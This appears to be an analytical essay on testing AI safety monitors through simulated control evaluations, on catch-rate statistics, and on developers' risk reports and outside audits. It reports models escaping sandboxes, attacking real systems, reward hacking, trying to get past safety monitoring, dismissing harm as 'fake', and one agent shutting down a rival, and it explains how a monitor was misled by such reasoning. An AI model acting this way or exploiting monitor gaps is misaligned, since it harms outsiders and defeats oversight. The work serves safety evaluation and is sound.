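Anthropic had changed its hacking tests by the end of August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now follows a set of rules when it tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and asks every outside organisation that runs such tests to follow them too.

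The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and the testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses and try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

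Testers must also state which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if someone has left a connection open. The second statement may be false, as it was in July, and a model that relies on it may then misinterpret everything it finds. Testers should also check that the model can solve the exercise, since an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it.

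During the run, a monitor given the exercise's limits should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against them. If the model violates a limit, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic's internal version blocks the violating action before it takes effect. AISI is introducing similar monitoring and finer controls on network access. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

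These rules fit a simulated control evaluation imperfectly. If every tool is simulated, there is little to isolate, though a simulator that runs real code, as OpenAI's does, needs the same isolation as an agent. Stating the limits is more awkward, because the testers have told the agent to attempt harm, and a list of permitted actions would contradict that instruction unless it described only the simulation's boundaries. A monitor that ends the run at the first violation would also cut short the attempt that the testers want to observe, so they would need one monitor to keep the test safe, separate from the one being tested.

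### Testing safeguards on the incident records

The incidents gave Anthropic records of harmful actions that models had taken against real systems without being told to harm outsiders. In September, it ran several of its safeguards over the records of the three July incidents to see what the safeguards would have caught.

The monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents caught them reliably. The incidents were a harder test for safeguards that Anthropic had designed for other purposes, such as the filter that blocks risky actions when Claude Code works without asking for approval. That filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. The filter might not have prevented harm in that incident.

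Another monitor reviews transcripts afterward, mainly for sabotage. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions. The reasoning had described the surroundings as simulated, and the monitor had accepted that description.

Three incidents are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and all of them came from hacking exercises by one company's models. But a single filter's results ranged from 7% to 66%, which shows how much they can depend on the kind of attempt. A control evaluation built around one kind of attempt could produce a precise result that does not apply to another.

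### A deliberately mistrained model

Anthropic suspected that flaws in training had contributed to the July incidents. During training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. If it can earn them by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, it may learn to cheat. To test its suspicion, Anthropic further trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable.

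Giving the resulting model access to real systems would have been indefensible, so another language model simulated every tool call. In these simulations, the mistrained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked the surrounding infrastructure, and repeatedly tried to get past safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model did not misbehave to that degree before the extra training, nor did several of Anthropic's publicly available models.

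The September assessment reports results from a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic deliberately made the break-in easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The mistrained model carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%). None of the eight production models tested did so in any run.

It also built two other kinds of scenario with an internal version of Petri. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the rules, and the other a set of ordinary technical tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox. These are the shares of runs in which some of the models misbehaved:

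| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistrained Opus model | – | – | 38% |

The comparison between the mistrained model and the version from before the extra training is the most convincing part of this work. It doesn't require a perfect simulation, because both versions ran in the same one with the same faults. The extra training is therefore the most likely reason for the difference between them.

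The experiment can't show that reward hacking caused the July incidents, and Anthropic doesn't think it was the only cause. The experimental model was trained on a much higher proportion of flawed tasks than a production model is. The 38% figure also isn't an estimate of how often the mistrained model would attack the real Hugging Face, where it would need real skill and might recognise that the stakes were real.

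The zeros are even easier to misread. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but it had entered a real company's database a few months earlier. It also caused severe harm in 82% of the simulated hacking exercises. A developer who had run only the Hugging Face scenario would have seen nothing wrong with it. The models also rank differently from one column to the next. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate in the hacking exercise but tried to leave the sandbox more often than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

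### When the model thinks nothing is real

In every run of the simulated hacking exercise that ended in severe harm, the model had described some part of its situation as fake. Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had described the environment as a simulation, and they described it that way less often than Mythos 5 did.

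The models were also right that they were in a simulation. Anthropic says that this belief appears to make a model more likely to act harmfully, and that it cannot remove the effect from its results. The models may therefore have looked worse here than they would in real use. The automated auditor, which tries to bring out bad behaviour, probably raised the rates further.

A live test only partly avoids the problem. The models in July were on the real internet, but they mostly believed, or at least wrote, that they weren't. Sealing off a test does not hide that it is a test either. Earlier in the year, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of the operators.

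Heavy use of simulation could make models more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and the company suspects that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or application was fake. It was right each time that the site or application was fake, but a model that keeps this habit in deployment will sometimes be wrong and cause real harm.

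So a developer has to choose between tests that may hurt outsiders and simulated tests, in which a model has good reason to think that it can't hurt anyone. This is a serious flaw when simulations are used to measure propensity, and the size of the resulting error is unknown. It matters less in a control evaluation, though a model that thinks nothing is at stake could still make careless attempts and so inflate the catch rate.

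Simulated control evaluations can also err in the other direction, as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings suggests. If an agent writes that its surroundings are fake, a monitor that reads its reasoning may let through a harmful action that it would have flagged in deployment. Testers can check for this by showing the monitor each transcript again with those remarks removed. If the monitor then flags many more of the attempts, the original catch rate was too low, at least for an agent that believes its work is real.

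## What a given number of simulated attempts can show

Even a perfectly realistic simulation would give only an estimate of the catch rate, because testers can run only a limited number of attempts. If the safeguards miss *K* of *n* attempts, the measured miss rate is *K*/*n* and the measured catch rate is 1 − *K*/*n*.

### How false alarms limit the catch rate

Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of work. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor flags 0.1% of them. Engineers then have 1,000 false alarms to review each day. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, or full-time work for about ten people.

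If the agents also attempted harm ten times and the monitor flagged nine of the attempts, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Reviewers might well dismiss some of those nine real alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. So a monitor and its reviewers together can stop far fewer attempts than the monitor flags.

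The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off in auto mode, the filter that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Its quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. On a million harmless actions, that would mean 4,000 false alarms instead of 85,000.

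Which setting is better depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. In auto mode, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, which is much less disruptive than taking up an engineer's time. Two catch rates are comparable only if their false alarm rates are similar.

The miss rate is also harder to measure than the false alarm rate. Anthropic had 10,000 real actions for estimating false alarms but only 52 real dangerous actions for estimating misses, because Claude first had to attempt something dangerous in an ordinary session and somebody had to notice. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI also needs more control evaluations and adversarial testing before it can confidently measure how much its monitors miss in real traffic.

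### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose the safeguards catch all 100 attempts in a simulated test. A miss rate of zero would explain that, but so would a small miss rate and some luck. If the true miss rate is *m* and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

For a miss rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is about 37%, so a perfect score would be nothing unusual. To get an upper limit, testers look for the miss rate at which a perfect score would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *m*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

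*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors have used this approximation for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

After 100 catches in a row, the miss rate could still be close to 3%. The 95% confidence level means that a safeguard with a 3% miss rate would catch all 100 attempts in about one such test in twenty. It is not the probability that the true miss rate is below 3%, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

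Even a small miss rate *m* can make an eventual miss likely if attempts continue. The chance that at least one of *k* later attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ, which equals 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*) when *m* is at its upper limit.

| Attempts, all caught | Upper limit on miss rate | Upper limit on chance of a miss in 10 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
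| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

When *k* equals *n*, the limit is 95%. Stopping all 100 simulated attempts therefore doesn't rule out a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 succeeds.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results are still good evidence against reasonably common failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of trials, running 299 independent trials brings the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 trials.

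The limit also applies only if the testers use fresh attempts. If they fix the monitor after each miss and rerun the same 100 attempts until it catches them all, a perfect score is guaranteed. Anthropic avoided this when Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked auto mode. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the filter, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

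### Attempts that resemble each other

In another evaluation of auto mode, an outside company planted malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. With *n* = 720, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4%. But the company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%.

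The truth probably lies somewhere between, and a standard correction estimates where. If each group contains *g* attempts and the correlation within groups is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*].

A correlation of 0.1 would make the 720 attacks equivalent to about 380 independent ones, for a limit near 0.8%. Kaur cautions that putting the reduced count into the formula for a perfect score gives only a rough guide, and that modeling the correlation directly is better.

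Testers can easily overlook how similar the attempts are. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. In a simulated control evaluation, the same model usually makes every attempt. If it takes much the same approach in each of 100 tasks, the testers learn mostly about that one approach.

### What happens after a catch

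The figures for later attempts apply only if the attempts continue after the safeguards catch one. If the company shuts the agent down at the first alarm and the miss rate is 3%, the expected number of successes before the shutdown is 0.03, however long the agent would have continued. Auto mode lets Claude look for a safer approach after a block, but hands the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

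An agent's chance of success also depends on whether it loses its progress when caught. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that require several steps in order. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a 1% chance of success per try, and the agent gets 100 tries in total. Its chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, and about 1.8% if it keeps each step it has completed.

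The same record of failures can therefore support very different claims, depending on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. In the paper's example, an agent has failed ten times at each of four steps, and the testers want to show that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The record supports that claim for at least 169 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if they erase none. This is a reason to test the response to an alarm as well as the alarm itself, since an engineer might stop an agent but leave it with a stolen password, which would preserve some of its progress.

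### Estimating a rate from no cases

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Guidance on drug safety uses 3/*n* to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make them look more common than they are.

Zero is a poor guess too. A forecast of exactly zero treats the event as impossible, and OpenAI's measures of forecast error break down when a rate is zero, because one divides by it and the other takes its logarithm. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing. If a behaviour appears *K* times in *N* replies, the smoothed rate is

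(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

This estimate is equivalent to adding one more reply that counts half as a case and half as a non-case. Formally, it is the average estimate for someone who starts with the Beta(½, ½) distribution, a particular neutral assumption about the rate, and then sees the data. With no cases in 100 replies, the estimate is 0.5%. With 50 cases in 1,000, it is 5.04%, compared with an observed rate of 5%.

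When there are no cases, the estimate comes mostly from the added half case. Laplace smoothing, an older method, adds a whole case and a whole non-case, so no cases in 100 gives an estimated rate of about 1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no cases, and that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to bad decisions later.

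Suppose an old monitor missed 10 of 1,000 attempts and a new one missed none of 100. The old monitor looks better if we compare upper limits (1.7% against 3.0%), but the new one looks better if we compare smoothed rates (0.5% against 1.0%). Running a few hundred more attempts against the new monitor would be a better way to settle the question than arguing about which formula to use.

### Failures too rare for the sample

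Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of one million conversations contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

About nine in ten such simulations would therefore contain no case of it. A 95% chance of including a case would take about 30 million conversations, and a single case might go unnoticed. In their study, they assumed that the audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if there were at least ten examples. They could therefore rule out only behaviours more frequent than roughly 3 in 100,000, a rate that would produce about 20 examples on average in 700,000 conversations.

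Testers in a control evaluation avoid part of this problem by instructing the model to attempt harm. But the best opportunities for harm may be rare. If one task in 1,000 gives the agent access to the company's master passwords, a random sample of 500 tasks will more likely than not contain no such task.

Stratified sampling is a partial remedy. Testers divide the tasks into groups, take extra samples from the groups where failures seem likely, and then weight each group's results by its real share of tasks. In OpenAI's example, the true failure rate is one in 10 million, and every failure occurs within an identifiable group that makes up one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate inside that group is therefore one in 10,000, so a sample of 30,000 conversations from it would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the sample included three, the testers would multiply 3/30,000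 by 1/1,000 to get the true rate of one in 10 million. Without the weighting, they would overstate the rate by a factor of 1,000.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a more general version called importance sampling. If an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) in the skewed sample, a failure on *x* is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). With these weights, the estimate is right on average.

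OpenAI's monitoring has a similar design. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), lightweight detectors scan the models' activity, and a more careful reviewer examines everything they flag plus a random 5% of the rest. Each problem found in that sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, so OpenAI can estimate how many the detectors miss. The estimate excludes problems the reviewer also misses.

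Stratified sampling works only if the testers know roughly where to look and how common each group is. An adaptive search is better at finding failures that nobody expected. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that keep changing a task until the model misbehaves, partly to check whether the safeguards would detect the misbehavior. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* points out that finding a failure doesn't establish its probability. A search that ends in a failure after 10,000 adjustments doesn't show whether that failure would occur daily or once a century.

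### More runs of the wrong test

More runs reduce sampling error, the part of the error that comes from chance, but not the error caused by differences between the simulation and deployment. Those differences caused most of OpenAI's largest forecast errors.

Suppose the safeguards would catch 80% of attempts in deployment but catch 95% in the simulation, because the simulated tools give the attempts away. With 100 attempts, the testers might report 95%, with a confidence interval from about 89% to 98%. With 10,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 94.6% and 95.4%. Both intervals exclude the true figure, and the second looks far more trustworthy. The typical total error is

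√(bias² + standard error²).

The bias is 15 percentage points in both tests. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.2, but the total error only from 15.2 points to 15.0.

Auto mode's results show how much the choice of attempts can affect the measured miss rate. The filter missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, with a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 7%. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers and 17% of the real cases. These rates differ partly because the kinds of action differed and the filter changed. Still, a company that used the first figure, the most precise of the three, as the miss rate for real cases would underestimate it by a factor of about three. Anthropic likewise says that the 7% of Apollo's attacks that got past the strengthened filter should not be taken as the miss rate on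 real traffic.

Kaur shows that a test with no misses sets no upper limit on the miss rate in deployment without an assumption that links the two rates, since a kind of task that hardly appears in the test could make up most of the real work. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state such an assumption explicitly and add that their procedure doesn't test it. Testers could at least quantify their assumption. If they believe that the real miss rate is at most five times the simulated one, 100 catches in a row support an upper limit of about 15% rather than 3%, and they would need about 1,500 in a row to lower it to 1%. They would need other evidence for the factor of five, such as a comparison of simulated and real tool replies.

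A weak attacker causes a similar problem, whether the model lacks skill or isn't trying its hardest. Kaur's method shows how little evidence the attacker's failures can provide. Suppose a strong attacker gets past a bad monitor in 30% of attempts and past a good one in 3%. Ten catches in a row favour the good monitor by (0.97/0.70)¹⁰, or about 26 to 1. If a weak attacker gets past the two monitors in 2% and 1% of attempts, it takes about 320 catches in a row to reach the same odds. Those 320 catches would also give an upper limit of about 0.9% on the miss rate, which is close to the good monitor's 1% miss rate against the weak attacker but far below its 3% against the strong one.

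Kaur recommends a positive control, a trial of the procedure on a case where it ought to succeed. In a control evaluation, testers could run the same attacker against a deliberately weakened monitor. If that monitor also caught nearly everything, the attempts would be too easy to catch to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. An attacker that got past it would have passed only a minimum test, because beating a good monitor may take skill or effort that beating the weakened one did not.

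## How test results enter risk reports and outside reviews

Olmo and colleagues suggest using simulated control evaluations in risk assessments of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Developers usually present these assessments as risk reports, which are written arguments, with evidence, about how much danger their models pose. Most readers can't inspect the models or the developer's systems, so they have to judge the argument from what the developer publishes and what outside reviewers add.

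### Where a test of safeguards fits

A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it has no tendency to try, or that the safeguards would stop it. A simulated control evaluation supports only the argument about safeguards.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides an assessment into alignment, control, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The control part examines whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. A measured catch rate would belong in that part.

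The simplest way to combine evidence about the model with evidence about the safeguards is to multiply. If *a* is the probability that a model attempts serious harm and *m* is the probability that the safeguards miss the attempt, the probability of a successful attempt is

*a* × *m*.

With invented values of 2% for *a* and 10% for *m*, the probability is 0.2%. But *m* has to be the miss rate for the kind of model that would make such an attempt. A model that had hidden a harmful aim throughout its developer's tests would probably be good at hiding things, and the safeguards might miss half of its attempts. The probability would then be 1%.

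### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early risk report. Anthropic wrote it mainly about Claude Opus 4, as practice for assessing more capable models. It covers the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no figure because it did not think anyone understood the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one.

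The argument starts from three claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The evidence for the last claim came mostly from an alignment audit, which included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of people interacting with the model.

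One of the tests behind the claim about hiding, SHADE-Arena, looks a lot like a control evaluation. Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When it reasoned before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic used this result as evidence that the model was weak at hiding, but the test did not measure how often the safeguards around the company's own work would catch it. Anthropic also said it was not confident it had brought out the model's full ability.

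Direct tests of Anthropic's safeguards were scarce. In an informal pilot that the company describes as very small, a version of Opus 4 trained to help without refusing tried to set up an unauthorised copy of itself. It made little progress without triggering the company's security tools.

Anthropic then considered nine routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and rated how much each source of reassurance reduced the risk:

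| Route | Model's lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent poor work on safety research | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code for later models to exploit | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking confidential information | Moderate | Weak |
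| Copying itself to an outside computer and operating there | Moderate | Strong |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Strong | Moderate |

Propensity is rated at least moderate on every route, while monitoring is rated weak on three. For some routes, Anthropic also relied on other factors, such as ordinary computer security. It called its capability findings, alignment findings and safeguards all "load-bearing", meaning that a substantial change in any of them could greatly increase the risk.

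The table still understates how much depended on the model. The one strong rating for monitoring relied largely on the expectation that Opus 4 would reveal its plan in its reasoning and make visible mistakes. If Opus 4 had been better at hiding its intentions than Anthropic believed, both the alignment audit and the monitors would have been less reliable.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Opus 4 could reason about simple misaligned goals without writing them down. Anthropic might therefore have been overconfident about both the model's propensity to misbehave and the reliability of its own monitoring. A control evaluation would have given Anthropic separate evidence about the monitoring, provided that the model instructed to misbehave hid its aim as well as a model with a real reason to hide it.

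Anthropic also estimated that an automatic monitor that covers most internal use and can interrupt the model could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. The estimate may well be right, but the company had no measured catch rate to support it.

A published catch rate would also benefit from a list of circumstances that would cast doubt on it. Anthropic's pilot included such a list for applying its conclusion to later models. One circumstance was deploying a model on one of the nine routes where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were already outside the report's scope when Anthropic finished it in October 2025, partly because both were more aware of being tested.

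### What the 2026 reports changed

Risk reports became a regular practice in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a new policy under which Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The company promised only to "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) kept sabotage as its first threat. Anthropic wrote a separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that separate report with access to five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

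In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Japanese outlet ITmedia attributes the change to how models behaved in controlled tests. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Such behavior is evidence about how models tend to act, so the rating could rise without any change in the safeguards.

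The argument also became more detailed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case on misalignment into eight claims, two of which concern whether Anthropic would prevent the harm. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known, or is hidden but appears only in certain contexts, and only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is hidden and pervasive.

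A simulated control evaluation is most relevant to pervasive misalignment, because the testers tell the model to work against the company. Anthropic expresses much more confidence in the model there, calling severe hidden misalignment of this kind "very unlikely". It covers the safeguards more fully than in the pilot, including a section on evaluations of the monitor that reads records of the agents' work afterwards, but still seems to rely more on the model's character in the most dangerous case.

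Anthropic was also cautious about the monitoring evidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company said models may understand its monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, there is less reason to be confident that models can't exploit gaps in it.

Some gaps came from incomplete monitoring rather than from a model evading it. Two weeks after the August report, Anthropic wrote that its work on monitoring internal agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The July incidents happened in that kind of evaluation. A high catch rate for the monitor on Anthropic's coding agents could have been accurate and still irrelevant to those incidents.

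The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another lapse. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap was relevant to its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A catch rate applies only to work that the tested safeguards cover, so a risk report also has to establish how much work that is.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model and found weaknesses in the monitors, though METR reports that current models would find them very hard to exploit (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of the February section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the second. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August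 report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Four outside groups at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess parts of its safety work from inside the company. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes many of the agreements' terms.

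Apollo has the broadest assignment. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks by testers do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
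- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. A simulated control evaluation could help check the monitors, although none of the claims requires one. It would also test whether they raise the alarm in time, which the claim about detection doesn't cover.

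For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo will also be able to talk to researchers and run its own tests.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

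METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The review will include failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and METR will choose its own priorities. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, which would be closer to a control evaluation, but they have not settled its scope.

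Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work, with broader access, in early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

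### Whether this is the access OpenAI promised

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues they fall well short of this pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

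Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls METR's part extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Calvin still considers the collaborations reasonable if they lead to better ones. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed in a dispute over information sharing see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside assessors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised it.

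OpenAI says it gives assessors the access each evaluation needs, including some of the internal resources its own researchers use. It wants to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and it points out that the field has no standard rules for this work. It also says the agreements fulfill its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessment as a way to check the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots.

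OpenAI's approach makes sense for a well-defined question, such as how well a particular monitor works. But it is poor at finding blind spots, because an assessor who can examine only an agreed set of systems is unlikely to discover an agent that runs outside them. An assessor with an employee's access would be more likely to notice such an agent, as well as jobs that should be in a simulated control evaluation but aren't. The critics therefore have the stronger case on what Altman promised, though the agreements could still produce useful evidence.

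### The December commitments

On 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of the commitments in the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. They are also to announce by then a process for introducing internal controls to detect models gaining unexpected access to computer systems.

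Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

CNA reports no commitment that requires a company to test whether its safeguards would catch a model attempting harm. A company could hire an auditor and install a monitor without measuring how much the monitor misses. The January standards could add such a test, or an auditor could ask for one, but the announcement doesn't guarantee either. Anthropic's policy is similarly general. Mowshowitz writes that the company's risk reports include threat models, evidence and mitigations, but he lists no particular test of the mitigations.

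It is also unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes the accord as voluntary and says that the administration's AI task force discussed no new laws at its first meeting in October. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested a larger role for government, in which auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

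### Reading a published catch rate

If a company reports that its safeguards caught 95% of the attempts in a simulated control evaluation, readers first need to know who built the simulation. If the company chose the tasks, wrote the attacking model's instructions and decided which attempts counted, each choice could have raised the figure without anyone being dishonest. To make the figure easier to judge, an outside group could choose some of the tasks or supply its own attacker, and the company could state whether it had already tuned its safeguards on the same attempts.

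If one company's models carry out the attempts, simulate the tools and judge the results, they may all miss the same problems. Financial ties also matter. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it free access to their models and could withdraw it.

The company should then explain how it checked the simulation against reality, both on routine work and on the commands that decided whether an attempt succeeded. Readers could better interpret the 95% if they also knew the number of attempts, the false alarm rate, the number of refusals and the result against a deliberately weakened monitor.

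Readers also need to know which safeguards and which work the test covered. In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview and corrected it three days later. The correction clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Without it, a reader could easily have assumed that the result also applied to the untested parts.

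Developers have good reasons to withhold full descriptions of the attempts that a monitor missed. Such descriptions could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. But developers could usually publish how many attempts got through, how serious the harm would have been and whether they had since fixed the problem, and show the rest to an outside reviewer.

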